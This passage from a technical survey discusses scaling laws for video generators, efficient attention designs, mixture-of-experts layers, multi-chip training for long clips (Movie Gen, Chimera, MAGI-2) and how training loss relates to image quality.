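| Study | Largest model in the fit | Larger model | Compute (FLOPs) | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 0.26 billion | 1.07 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03% |
| Yin and colleagues | 0.26 billion | 0.72 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
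| *HunyuanVideo* | 6.6 billion | 13 billion | Not given | No forecast published |
| Besnier and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 9 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 3.6% |

Yin and colleagues extrapolated furthest in compute, by a factor of about 30, and Besnier and colleagues furthest in model size, by a factor of 8. Researchers can also check a power law within the measured range by fitting parts of the curve separately and comparing their slopes. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) separately fitted the middle and final thirds of each observed compute frontier.

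Commercial models are far larger than any model in these tests. In November 2026, Sand.ai announced a video generator with 480 billion parameters, of which about 28 billion are active for each token. *MAGI-2* (2026) reports 4 trillion tokens of training data. One pass over that data would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs by the $6ND$ rule, excluding attention between pairs of tokens. That is roughly 400 times the compute of Valeo's largest run.

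Sand.ai reports that validation loss fell steadily as it scaled up from a preview model with about 6 billion active parameters. Its announcement includes no scaling law or advance forecast, so readers can't tell whether the loss fell as much as expected.

The gap in clip length may matter as much as the gap in compute. The tested laws come from low-resolution clips of at most five seconds and a few thousand tokens each. Meta's longest training clips had about 73,000 tokens, and Sand.ai's model generates up to 30 seconds of video. Yin and colleagues did not study how resolution or frame rate changes the law, and they warn that higher resolutions and larger models may need new fits.

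The published evidence supports using a video scaling law to forecast total loss to within a few percent for runs ten to thirty times larger than those used to fit it, on similar clips. A commercial developer relying on these studies would have to extrapolate much further, and to a different kind of clip. Large laboratories may have tested their own laws at that scale, but they have not published any such results.

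## Cheaper attention and sparse models for long token sequences

The longer clips that commercial video generators handle also require more computation per token. Nearly all the computation in a short sequence is multiplication by the network's weights, but as the sequence gets long, attention between pairs of tokens comes to make up most of it.

### When attention takes over

In a transformer block of width $d$, the attention layer computes its queries, keys, values and output with four weight matrices of $d^2$ parameters each. The feed-forward network usually has a hidden layer four times as wide as the block, which adds $8d^2$ parameters. Each of these $12d^2$ parameters is used in two operations per token, so the weights require about $24d^2$ FLOPs per token.

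Attention compares a token's query with the keys of all $L$ tokens, which takes $2Ld$ FLOPs. It then averages the $L$ values, giving more weight to those whose keys matched the query, and that takes another $2Ld$. The two costs compare as

$$\frac{\text{attention}}{\text{weights}}=\frac{4Ld}{24d^2}=\frac{L}{6d}$$

Attention therefore takes the larger share of compute once $L$ exceeds $6d$. The ratio also holds for training, because the backward pass increases the compute for both parts by the same factor.

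*Wan* (2025), Alibaba's report on its open video generator Wan 2.1, uses the same attention term. The larger Wan model has 14 billion parameters and blocks of width 5,120, so attention accounts for most of the computation above about 31,000 tokens. A five-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels has 75,600 tokens. The table applies the formula to that width.

| Input | Tokens | Attention's share of compute | Actual compute relative to $6ND$ |
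|---|---|---|---|
| 512-pixel image | 1,024 | 3% | 1.03 |
| Five-second clip, 512 by 512 | 21,504 | 41% | 1.7 |
| Five-second clip, 1280 by 720 | 75,600 | 71% | 3.5 |
| Very long sequence | 1,000,000 | 97% | 34 |

*Wan* reports that attention takes up to 95 percent of training time at a million tokens, which is close to the formula's figure. The last column shows how much the $6ND$ rule undercounts training compute.

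Increasing the model width $d$ at a fixed clip length reduces attention's share of the compute, because the compute for attention grows as $d$ and the compute for the weights grows as $d^2$. More efficient attention therefore saves a smaller fraction of the total in wider models, unless the clips also get longer.

### A shifted curve or a steeper one

If the reducible loss falls with training compute as $kC^{-p}$, a design that halves the compute needed to reach any given loss lowers $k$ but leaves $p$ unchanged. With $p = 0.163$, the exponent implied by the image scaling law of Ge and colleagues, the reducible loss would be 11 percent lower at every compute budget.

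If a design raises the scaling exponent, its advantage grows with compute. Raising the exponent from 0.163 to 0.179 would save no compute at the budget where the two curves meet. At a hundred times that budget, it would reduce the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.5, and at ten thousand times by a factor of 2.3. A design that uses less compute can also raise the loss floor by discarding information the network needs, in which case its early advantage eventually disappears.

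To tell these cases apart, researchers have to train both designs at several widely spaced compute budgets, with a suitable model size and learning rate for each. Few published comparisons do this.

### Stronger compression

The simplest way to reduce attention computation is to give the transformer fewer tokens. Halving the number of tokens along each side of the frame leaves a quarter as many tokens and a sixteenth as many token pairs. *Wan* lists the compression used by several video autoencoders, and the last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

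| Autoencoder | Compression (time × height × width) | Numbers per latent cell | Cells relative to Wan | Pixel values per latent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1 × 8 × 8 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Wan, HunyuanVideo | 4 × 8 × 8 | 16 | 1 | 48 |
| Mochi | 6 × 8 × 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 96 |
| Step-Video | 8 × 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.13 | 96 |

Step-Video's autoencoder produces an eighth as many cells as Wan's, but each cell holds four times as many numbers. With the same patch size, the transformer would process an eighth as many tokens, and attention would compare a sixty-fourth as many pairs of tokens. Attention would therefore need less computation, but each token would be harder to predict because it would contain more numbers.

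Alibaba compared the autoencoders by how accurately and quickly they reconstruct videos. That doesn't show how well a generator learns from each autoencoder's latents, and the generators' losses aren't comparable across autoencoders. To find out whether stronger compression changes the scaling exponent, researchers would need to evaluate the decoded videos from generators of several sizes using a common measure.

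### Skipping most pairs

Most attention weights in a trained video transformer are close to zero, so the model could skip most pairs of tokens if it could identify the important ones with little computation. Fixed patterns avoid that step by restricting each token to, for example, a window of neighbours or its own frame, but they miss important tokens elsewhere.

*Faster Video Diffusion with Trainable Sparse Attention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents VSA, a method that chooses which tokens to compare based on their content. VSA divides the latent video into cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 tokens and averages each cube into a single summary. A coarse attention step compares the summaries, which takes little computation because there are 64 times fewer summaries than tokens. For each cube, VSA then picks the 32 best-matching cubes and runs ordinary attention on the tokens inside them. Learned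 gates combine the coarse and fine results. In a sequence of 16,384 tokens, or 256 cubes, the fine step skips 87.5 percent of the token pairs.

The cubes also suit the hardware. Graphics chips process blocks of numbers together, so skipping scattered individual pairs saves little time. Smaller blocks gave a slightly lower loss but ran less than half as fast.

To compare VSA with simpler patterns, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters with two compute budgets:

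| Attention | Loss at 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | Loss at 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1388 | 0.1270 |
| Compressed keys and values | 0.1528 | 0.1428 |
| Separate space and time | 0.1357 | 0.1303 |
| Strided window | 0.1327 | 0.1271 |
| VSA | 0.1316 | 0.1269 |

At the smaller budget, the strided window has a clear lead over full attention. At the larger one, full attention is very slightly ahead of the strided window, and the pattern that separates space and time is well behind. An experiment that stopped at the smaller budget would have favoured both patterns over full attention. Because the curves cross, the fixed patterns must do more than shift them. However, all the models are the same size, so the crossing mainly shows what a 120-million-parameter network can reach with long training, and doesn't give the scaling exponent for models that grow with compute.

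Zhang and colleagues trained models with VSA, a form of sparse attention, and with full attention at sizes from 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A VSA model with 410 million parameters reached nearly the same loss as full attention with 2.53 times less training compute. The two fitted curves were parallel, which the researchers interpret as the same saving at every size. This is the most direct evidence that a form of sparse attention shifts the scaling curve without changing its exponent.

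If clips stay the same length, the saving must eventually shrink as models get wider. By the compute formula, an eightfold cut in attention at 16,384 tokens reduces total compute 3.8-fold in blocks of width 512, twofold at width 2,048, and only 1.3-fold at width 8,192. The scaling curves could still look parallel over a modest range of model sizes, which would hide this decline. The saving would be larger for longer clips.

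The best number of cubes also depends on the amount of training compute. With 61,440 tokens, selecting 16 cubes gave a lower loss than selecting 32 at 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, but 32 did better at 10²¹. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the best number keeps rising with compute, and that full attention would be best with unlimited compute. If so, a laboratory that reuses the sparsity setting from its small runs in a large one would end up with a higher loss than necessary.

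Developers can also add sparsity to a finished model. *MC-Sparse* (2026) distinguishes methods that need training from training-free methods, which approximate full attention in an existing model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan to use VSA, which made attention six times faster but reduced generation time only from 31 to 18 seconds. The VSA version scored 80.95 percent on VBench, a set of automatic video-quality tests, compared with 81.57 percent for a copy fine-tuned on the same data with full attention.

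Training with sparse attention from the start may be harder to reproduce. *EFlow* (2026), a study of fast video generators, reports pronounced instability with VSA-style attention under standard settings.

### Replacing pairs with a running summary

Linear attention avoids comparing pairs altogether. Ordinary attention passes each match between a query and a key through an exponential function (the softmax), so it has to calculate every match separately. If the match is instead a simple product of two feature vectors, $\phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)$, the sum can be rearranged:

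$$\sum_j \big(\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j \;=\; S^\top\phi(q_i),\qquad S=\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top$$

The matrix $S$ is the same for every query, so the network builds it once and each token reads from it. Attention layers split their width into parallel heads. If each head has width $d_h$, building and reading $S$ takes about $4d\,d_h$ FLOPs per token, as much as ordinary attention over $d_h$ tokens. With heads 128 wide, each token in a long film therefore needs no more compute for this step than it would for ordinary attention over a 128-token sequence.

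But $S$ stays the same size however long the video is. As more tokens are added to it, their details blend together, and the network can no longer recover each one exactly. The summary also doesn't record where tokens are, although nearby parts of a video are the most closely related. SANA-Video, as described in *EFlow*, therefore combines linear attention with convolutions across space and time.

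Hybrids keep some softmax attention to make up for the lost precision. *Video DeltaNet* (2026) uses softmax attention for nearby tokens and a few fixed reference points, and a linear summary for the rest of the video. The work was motivated by tests of MiniMax H3, a video generator, in which softmax attention took more than 85 percent of the denoising network's running time. The researchers converted a pretrained model in stages, which avoids training a new one but provides no scaling curve for the hybrid.

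### Chimera, a hybrid with one global layer in four

Chimera, Adobe's image and video generator, was trained as a hybrid from the beginning. Three of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention from language modelling. These layers read the text first and then the video, frame by frame and row by row, updating a summary matrix at each token:

$$S_t=(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

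The factor $\alpha_t$ fades old content at a separate rate for each channel of the key. The bracket then removes some of what the matrix already stores under key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$ in its place. The factor $\beta_t$ controls the strength of both the removal and the writing. Replacing old content this way limits the blending that occurs when a network only adds to its summary.

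Flattening a video into one sequence separates neighbouring tokens. In a 720p clip, a token and the one directly below it are 80 positions apart. Chimera therefore uses a short convolution before each update to mix every visual token with its neighbours in height and width and in the frames just before it. This supplies local order, so Chimera needs no separate positional encoding.

Every fourth layer uses full attention, so any token can draw on any other, including those in later frames. These layers compress the keys and values to save memory but still compare every pair of tokens. The hybrid's attention compute therefore still grows with the square of the sequence length, at about a quarter of the rate for full attention in every layer. In blocks as wide as Wan's, attention over a million tokens would still take roughly eight times as much compute as multiplying by the weights.

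Ge and colleagues compared the hybrid with a version that used ordinary softmax attention in place of the linear layers, at about 2 billion active parameters. At 255,000 tokens, the hybrid was 2.14 times faster. The softmax version ran out of memory at about 152,000 tokens on the same 80-gigabyte chip.

### Where the sevenfold gain comes from

To measure training efficiency, Ge and colleagues built 2-billion-parameter versions of several designs and trained them on the same data. Chimera's dense version needed 1.7 times less compute than the Wan 2.1 design to reach a loss of 0.149. They put the full system's advantage at 7.3 times, although the compute figures in their detailed comparison give 6.8:

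| Design | FLOPs to reach a loss of 0.149 | Gain over Wan |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 4.29 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 |
| Z-Image | 3.75 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |
| Chimera, dense | 2.55 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 |
| With experts | 1.76 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 |
| With parallel residual streams | 1.50 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 |
| With HeteroP | 0.63 × 10²⁰ | 6.8 |

The parallel residual streams keep four running versions of each token, which every layer learns to read and update. Together with the experts, these streams bring the architectural gain to a factor of 2.9. The rest of the total gain comes from the HeteroP tuning rules. Better tuning might have helped the Wan design too, so the total overstates the advantage of Chimera's architecture.

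The comparison also covers only the start of training. The $6ND$ rule implies that the full system had processed about 5 billion tokens when it reached the target loss, fewer than three per active parameter. Under the image law, the best model for that budget is about a sixth as large. The result therefore shows how quickly an oversized model learns at first. The gain could be larger or smaller if each design used its best size at each budget. A single target loss also can't show whether the gain grows with compute.

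### Thirty seconds from five-second training

Many transformers encode each token's position, and a video longer than the training clips contains positions that never occurred in training. To test whether Chimera avoids this problem, Ge and colleagues used a model trained on five-second clips to generate videos of up to 30 seconds. They generated 512 videos per length, scored only the last five seconds of each, and compared the results with each model's five-second videos.

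Chimera's FID rose by 6.5 percent, from 77.1 to 82.1, compared with 50.5 percent for the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 and 53.6 percent for HunyuanVideo-1.5. FID is computed on individual frames, so it captures little about motion. Fréchet Video Distance, the corresponding score for whole clips, worsened by 20.9 percent for Chimera and by about 34 percent for each of the other two.

The gap is smaller when the evaluation includes motion. The test also used a resolution and frame rate outside the other models' normal settings, which may have hurt their results. The result fits Ge and colleagues' explanation, but the three models also differ in data and training, so the test can't separate the effect of how they handle position from the effects of those differences.

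### Experts for visual tokens

Once attention takes little compute, the feed-forward network accounts for most of the rest, since it holds two-thirds of a standard block's weights. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The total parameter count measures how much the model can store, while the active parameter count measures how much it computes per token. A mixture of experts helps less when attention takes most of the compute. In Wan's 720p case, the feed-forward layers account for only about a fifth of the total, so a dense model could double their width with about 19 percent more compute.

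A small network called the router scores every expert for each token $u$. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the selected set $T(u)$:

$$y(u)=\sum_{i\in T(u)} g_i(u)\,E_i(u)$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ its weight, calculated from the router's score. In Chimera, the router selects the 8 highest-scoring of 56 experts. Each expert is an eighth as wide as the dense network it replaces, so the computation stays the same while the stored feed-forward parameters increase sevenfold. The final model has 11 billion parameters in total and 2 billion active.

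This method, token choice, can overload a few experts. An expert that receives many tokens early improves faster, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens. Chips holding other experts then sit idle until the busy one finishes, and the experts that receive few tokens learn little. Ge and colleagues prevent this by adding a small correction to each expert's score during selection, which rises when the expert is underused and falls when it is overused. The busiest expert received about 1.5 times its fair share of tokens with the correction, compared with more than six times soon after training began without it.

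*EC-DIT* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study, reversed the selection by using expert choice, in which each expert takes the same number of its highest-scoring tokens. With 256 image tokens, 32 experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes 16 tokens. This gives the experts equal loads, but the tokens get different amounts of computation. Maps of the routing show more experts processing main objects and lettering than plain backgrounds, where some tokens skip the expert layer.

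Expert choice suits diffusion because the network processes the whole image at once, so it can rank all the tokens together. A language model generating one token at a time can't rank a token against those it hasn't generated yet. However, the method makes tokens compete for computation. During training, Apple grouped 1,024 tokens from eight partly masked images, so the computation an image received could depend on the others in its group.

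### What Apple gained from 97 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues trained dense models and sparse expert-choice models on about 1.2 billion image-text pairs at 256 by 256 pixels. The table gives their results on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether pictures show the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions. The three smaller sparse models have 32 experts per expert layer, and the largest has 64.

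| Dense parameters | Dense score | Sparse parameters (total) | Sparse parameters (active) | Sparse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 billion | 67.1% | 6.08 billion | 1.62 billion | 69.4% |
| 2.35 billion | 67.8% | 13.5 billion | 2.71 billion | 70.9% |
| 4.50 billion | 68.9% | 32.2 billion | 5.18 billion | 70.9% |
| 8.03 billion | Not tabulated | 97.2 billion | 8.27 billion | 71.7% |

The smallest sparse model scored higher than a dense model with almost three times as many active parameters. On a second test of prompt-following it scored slightly lower, 74.6 against 75.0, so its advantage depends on the test. Expert choice beat token choice on GenEval at every matched size and number of experts, usually by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

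In the training curves, sparse models at the second size reached about the same loss in 200,000 steps as the dense model did in 400,000. The sparse models have 15 percent more active parameters, so the dense model used roughly 1.7 times as much compute to reach that loss. Generation took 20 to 28 percent longer with the sparse models.

Ge and colleagues found a similar gain of about 1.5 from adding experts to Chimera, which they consider much weaker than is common in language models. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a robotics video model. With 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, the model came close to the training loss of a dense 14-billion-parameter model. However, comparisons made early in training can favour the smaller active network, because a large dense model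 has had little time to benefit from its size.

Ma and colleagues kept the active size at 1.4 billion parameters and found a significant improvement from 64 to 128 experts but only a marginal one from 128 to 256. At a million tokens, the 30-billion-parameter sparse model was 2.59 times faster than the dense 14-billion-parameter model. The speedup was smaller than the nearly fivefold difference in active parameters because both models still had to compute full attention.

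It is unclear whether mixture-of-experts layers change the scaling exponent. Apple's gains on GenEval at the three smaller sizes were 2.3, 3.0 and 2.0 points, with no upward trend. This pattern would fit a shift in the loss curve with no change in exponent, but a benchmark score is a poor substitute for a loss curve. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of such networks that falls with more data at the same rate as for dense networks, though real networks could improve faster than the limit does.

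Ma and colleagues trained sparse mixture-of-experts models with up to 120 billion total and 11 billion active parameters. The larger models had lower loss after the same number of steps, but each step took more compute, and the researchers stopped these runs early. Without dense models of matching active size over the same range, the runs can't show whether the advantage of using experts grows with scale.

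## Training clusters for very long sequences

Sparse attention and expert layers reduce the computation per token, but the model and the clip still have to fit in the memory of the training chips. With the number formats most laboratories use, each parameter takes about 16 bytes during training: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and twelve for the optimiser state. The optimiser state is a high-precision copy of the weight plus two running averages that set the size of each adjustment. Meta's Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters, so these take about 480 gigabytes, far more than the 80 gigabytes that each of Meta's H100 chips holds.

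Long clips also need memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. Movie Gen represents each token with 6,144 numbers. For a clip of 73,000 tokens, storing just the inputs to its 48 blocks takes about 43 gigabytes, and storing the results inside the blocks would take several times more. Training programs often discard those inner results and recalculate them during the backward pass, as Ge and colleagues do in every block of Chimera.

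### What the chips divide and what they exchange

Sharded data parallelism gives each chip different training examples and a fraction of the weights, gradients and optimiser state. Before a layer runs, the chips exchange their pieces of its weights so that each chip briefly has the whole layer. In the backward pass they add up their gradients, and each chip keeps the part for its own weights. The amount they exchange depends on the size of the model, not the length of the clip. But each chip still processes whole examples, and *Scaling Video Training with Parallelism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single video can be too long for one chip.

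Tensor parallelism divides the computation inside each layer. If four chips share a feed-forward network, each holds a quarter of the weights, computes a quarter of the hidden units and gets a partial result for every token. The chips then add up their partial results, and they need a similar exchange in the backward pass. This traffic grows with the length of the clip, and for a 73,000-token clip the result they add up is about 0.9 gigabytes each time. Steps such as normalisation treat every token separately, so Meta divides the tokens among the chips for those steps instead of having each chip repeat them for the whole clip. Meta calls this sequence parallelism.

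Context parallelism splits the clip's tokens among the chips, and each chip keeps its share throughout the network. (Chen and colleagues call this "sequence parallelism" too.) The chips then need to exchange data only for attention, because computing it for one token requires the keys and values of all the others. In the simplest method, every chip keeps its own queries and collects all the keys and values. In a variant called Ring Attention, the chips pass blocks of keys and values around a ring, and each computes with one block while the next is arriving.

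A method called Ulysses rearranges the data instead. Before attention, the chips trade pieces so that each one has every token but only some of the attention heads. Afterwards they trade back. Suppose $P$ chips share $L$ tokens of width $d$. In the forward pass of one attention layer, each chip receives

$$\text{collecting keys and values: } 2Ld\,\frac{P-1}{P}\qquad\quad \text{trading heads: } 4Ld\,\frac{P-1}{P^2}$$

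numbers. The amounts are equal for two chips, but with eight chips, trading heads moves only a quarter as much data. On its own, however, this method can't use more chips than there are heads. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), which describes training for an interactive video model, uses it to divide sequences of up to 360,000 tokens among eight chips, about 45,000 tokens each.

### Movie Gen, from small images to long clips

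Meta trained Movie Gen on up to 6,144 H100 chips, with eight in each server. The table shows how Meta divided the work as the training examples grew. The token counts are for the longest clips, which have 256 frames.

| Training stage | Tokens per example | Tensor split | Context split | Examples per server | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-pixel images | 256 | None | None | 48 | 1,536 |
| 256-pixel video | 8,192 | 4 chips | None | 4 | 3,072, then 6,144 |
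| 768-pixel video, early | 73,728 | 4 chips | None | 2 | 6,144 |
| 768-pixel video, late | 73,728 | 4 chips | 2 groups | 1 | 6,144, then 4,096 |

For small images, sharded data parallelism was enough, and each chip processed six images at a time. By the end, a single clip occupied all eight chips of a server. This keeps data exchanges between the chips working on a clip on the fast links inside the server, while the slower network between servers carries weights and gradients.

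Meta built the Movie Gen transformer to resemble Llama 3, but training on long video demands more of a cluster than training on text. Every token in Movie Gen attends to the whole clip, while a language model's tokens attend only to earlier tokens, which roughly halves the time attention takes. Llama 3 also shares keys and values between attention heads, which Movie Gen does not. According to *Movie Gen*, sharing makes the keys and values eight times smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so context parallelism sends much less data.

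### Short images and long clips in one batch

All the chips have to finish a training step before they can combine their gradients, so the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. Meta reduced the differences in how long the chips take by sorting its videos by length into buckets, so that every clip in a bucket has the same shape. Clips of 4 to 8 seconds became 16 latent frames, clips of 8 to 12 seconds became 24, and longer ones became 32.

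Chimera's training data varies more, mixing images of 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels with five-second clips at 180p and 360p. A 360p clip has about 19,000 tokens, more than 70 times as many as the smallest image. Packing many small images into one long sequence evens out the token counts but not the attention computation. Seventy-four small images contain about as many tokens as the clip, but each token attends only to tokens in its own image, so attention covers about 1/74 as many pairs of tokens.

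Ge and colleagues therefore balance the work twice in each step. They first balance the autoencoder's work, which they estimate from the number of pixels. Within each server, the program takes the images and clips from largest to smallest and gives each one to the chip with the least work so far. For example, if two chips share jobs of size 10, 6, 5, 4 and 3, each gets 14 units of work. The chips then send the compressed latents back to the chips that the images and clips came from.

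A second balancer redistributes the packed sequences before the first transformer block. Its workload estimate adds a term that grows with the number of tokens, for the linear attention layers, to one that grows with the square of that number, for the full attention layers. The results and gradients later return to the original chips. Both balancers move data only if the estimated reduction in the longest job exceeds a small threshold.

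The transformer balancer moves whole sequences, so it can't even out the load when one clip takes more than a chip's equal share of the time. That clip has to be split, but an even split of the tokens can still leave the work uneven. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in LongLive-2.0, which generates video in successive chunks. Its training sequence contains a clean copy of the earlier video followed by the noisy chunks the model has to predict. Cutting this sequence into equal parts gives some chips only clean tokens, which don't count towards the loss. LongLive-2.0 instead gives each chip the clean and noisy versions of the same stretch of video. Each chip also runs the autoencoder on its stretch, plus a short overlap with the previous stretch.

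With this layout and a four-bit number format, a training step took 40 seconds for 16-second videos and 640 seconds for 64-second videos. That was 1.3 and 2.1 times faster than ordinary splitting with 16-bit numbers, though these figures combine the effects of the layout and the number format. Even with both improvements, each step took 16 times as long when the video was four times as long.

### MAGI-2 and the traffic between experts

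Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic between chips. Sand.ai's generator MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active. At two bytes each, the weights alone take 960 gigabytes, more than the memory of an eight-chip H100 server. Sand.ai released a smaller version in August 2026, described in *MAGI-2 Preview*, that has 114 billion parameters and generates 10-second clips with sound.

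The standard way to train such a model is expert parallelism, which stores different experts on different chips. The router chooses experts for each token, and the program sends a copy of the whole token to every chip that holds one of them, then collects the results. *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (Cui, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with this method. The traffic grows in proportion to the number of experts chosen, chips with less work wait for those holding popular experts, and the chips must exchange data sizes before the data itself. Sand.ai adds that mixing video, audio and reference material often makes the imbalance worse.

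Cui and colleagues' alternative, which Sand.ai adopted, cuts each token into slices before any routing takes place:

$$[x_1,\dots,x_H]=\mathrm{split}(W_{\text{in}}\,x),\qquad y=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{concat}\big(f_1(x_1),\dots,f_H(x_H)\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ mixes the numbers that represent token $x$, and the result is split into $H$ slices, called heads. Each $f_i$ is a separate small mixture of experts with its own router, and $W_{\text{out}}$ combines their outputs. One chip holds all the experts for a given head, so the program can send it that slice of every token before routing, which then happens entirely within the chip. Some experts may still receive more tokens than others, but because they share a chip, no other chip has to wait for them.

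The smaller Preview model splits tokens of 3,072 numbers into 12 heads of 256, according to a Chinese press report, 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026). If four chips shared the heads, each would receive 768 numbers per token, regardless of routing. Expert parallelism with eight experts per token could require sending as many as 24,576 numbers per token. However, the number of heads limits how many chips can share the work when it is split by heads, unless developers combine this with another method.

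Cui and colleagues tested the design on language models. A model with 4 billion parameters trained in 34 hours, compared with 55 for a standard mixture of experts, and performed about as well. Part of the speedup came from a faster way of running the experts within each chip. For MAGI-2, Sand.ai reports training about 22 percent faster than with LatentMoE, an earlier design that shrinks tokens before sending them to experts but still routes them first. *MAGI-2* describes this as a comparison at 480 billion parameters and equal compute. If the saved time were used for 22 percent more training compute, the image scaling law of Ge and colleagues would predict a reducible loss about 3 percent lower.

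The separate routers might also improve the model, since different slices of a token could use experts suited to appearance, movement or sound. But *MAGI-2* says Sand.ai's choice was driven "less by pure modeling gains than by hardware and systems scalability". The rest of the company's training software is also meant to help training scale. One component divides the experts' weights and optimiser state among chips, and another speeds up the experts' calculations.

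Sand.ai promised a technical report with the full architecture and system details, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Its announcement shows the label "3 Weeks" beside the figure of 4 trillion training tokens, which presumably means the length of the training run. If so, the run would have needed about 900 H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed, according to the $6ND$ rule, and more to compute attention over long clips.

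### Longer clips or evidence about scaling

Meta made most of the changes to Movie Gen's training system to handle longer clips. It cites both the model's size and the length of its sequences as reasons for combining several kinds of parallelism. But it trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on small images without tensor or context parallelism, and added them only for video.

Memory also limited Meta's output resolution. The main model generates video at up to 768 pixels to keep the number of tokens down, and a separate 7-billion-parameter network enlarges the video. Meta could train that network only on 14-frame clips, so the network enlarges longer videos in overlapping pieces. This caused visible inconsistencies where the pieces met, which Meta reduced by averaging the overlapping frames at each denoising step.

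Scaling evidence influenced Chimera more directly. Ge and colleagues say they chose its 2 billion active parameters using their fitted laws and their training budget. Their load balancers address uneven workloads, a problem that any model trained on such a mixture of images and clips would have, regardless of the scaling evidence.

Sand.ai's decisions are harder to classify. It switched from dense models to mixtures of experts in November 2025. 智东西 explains that enlarging a dense model raises the computation for every token, but may not improve quality in proportion. Mixtures of experts had already reduced this problem in language models, so the switch relied partly on scaling results from another field. Besides the falling validation loss, Sand.ai reports an Elo rating 152 points above the Preview's, which it attributes to scaling up model size, systems and data together. It also changed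 the post-training, so the Elo gain can't show how much the extra parameters contributed.

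## Whether lower loss means better images and videos

Validation loss and viewers' ratings don't have to improve together, because the loss measures how well a network predicts velocities from blends of real images and noise, while viewers judge finished pictures that a sampler builds over many steps. Sand.ai presents MAGI-2's falling validation loss and higher Elo rating as results of the same scaling effort.

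### Where loss and quality come apart

The loss gives equal weight to every number in the latent, but viewers notice a sixth finger at once and rarely care where each blade of grass is. Suppose a hand covers 10 of an image's 1,024 tokens. If one network's error is 20 percent higher than another's on those tokens and the same elsewhere, its total loss is only about 0.2 percent higher, which is about the typical prediction error of the image scaling law from Ge and colleagues.

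The loss is also an average over noise levels, in proportions that the developer chooses. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, compared 61 training formulations while developing Stable Diffusion 3. One used mostly noisy blends, with about two-thirds of its training examples between 60 and 83 percent noise and only about one in a thousand below 30 percent. They measured how well images fit their prompts with the CLIP score, which comes from a network trained to match pictures with captions. On ImageNet, this model had a slightly better CLIP score than a model trained evenly across noise levels (0.254 against 0.247), but its FID was more than twice as high (114 against 50). This is probably because the sampler determines an image's composition while the blend is still noisy and its textures near the end, where this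 model had little training.

Guidance separates loss from quality further. With a guidance strength of $w$, the sampler replaces the network's velocity with

$$\tilde v = v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for a missing caption. At $w=1$ this is the ordinary prediction, whose error the loss measures. Developers usually set $w$ higher, so the sampler follows a velocity that would have a larger squared error than the network's own best estimate. The images generally look better anyway, and guidance greatly improved the original diffusion transformer's FID without changing its weights or its loss.

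The number of sampling steps matters because the network trains on blends of real images and noise, while the sampler feeds it the results of its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up. The formulation that Esser and colleagues ranked best with 50 steps had an average rank of only 8.5 with five. Using fewer steps also hurt larger models less. Cutting the steps from 50 to five lowered the CLIP score by 4.3 percent for a 15-block network and by 2.7 percent for a 38-block one, so the larger model's advantage looks greater at five steps than at 50.

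### Loss and quality in Stable Diffusion 3

Esser and colleagues found that lower loss went with better images when they changed only model size and training length. They trained networks of up to 8 billion parameters for 500,000 steps of 4,096 images at 256 by 256 pixels, using up to 5 × 10²² FLOPs. To get a steadier estimate of validation loss, they measured it at evenly spaced noise levels and averaged the results. As the loss fell, people preferred the images more often, and scores rose on two tests of prompt-following, GenEval and T2I-CompBench. The researchers describe the correlation as high but don't give a figure for it.

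The table shows GenEval scores for four of the networks after further training at 512 pixels. The sizes of the 18-block and 30-block networks are estimates based on the number of parameters growing as the cube of depth.

| Blocks | Parameters | Overall | Counting | Position | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.9 billion | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 2 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
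| 30 | 4 billion | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 38 | 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 38, after preference tuning | 8 billion | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

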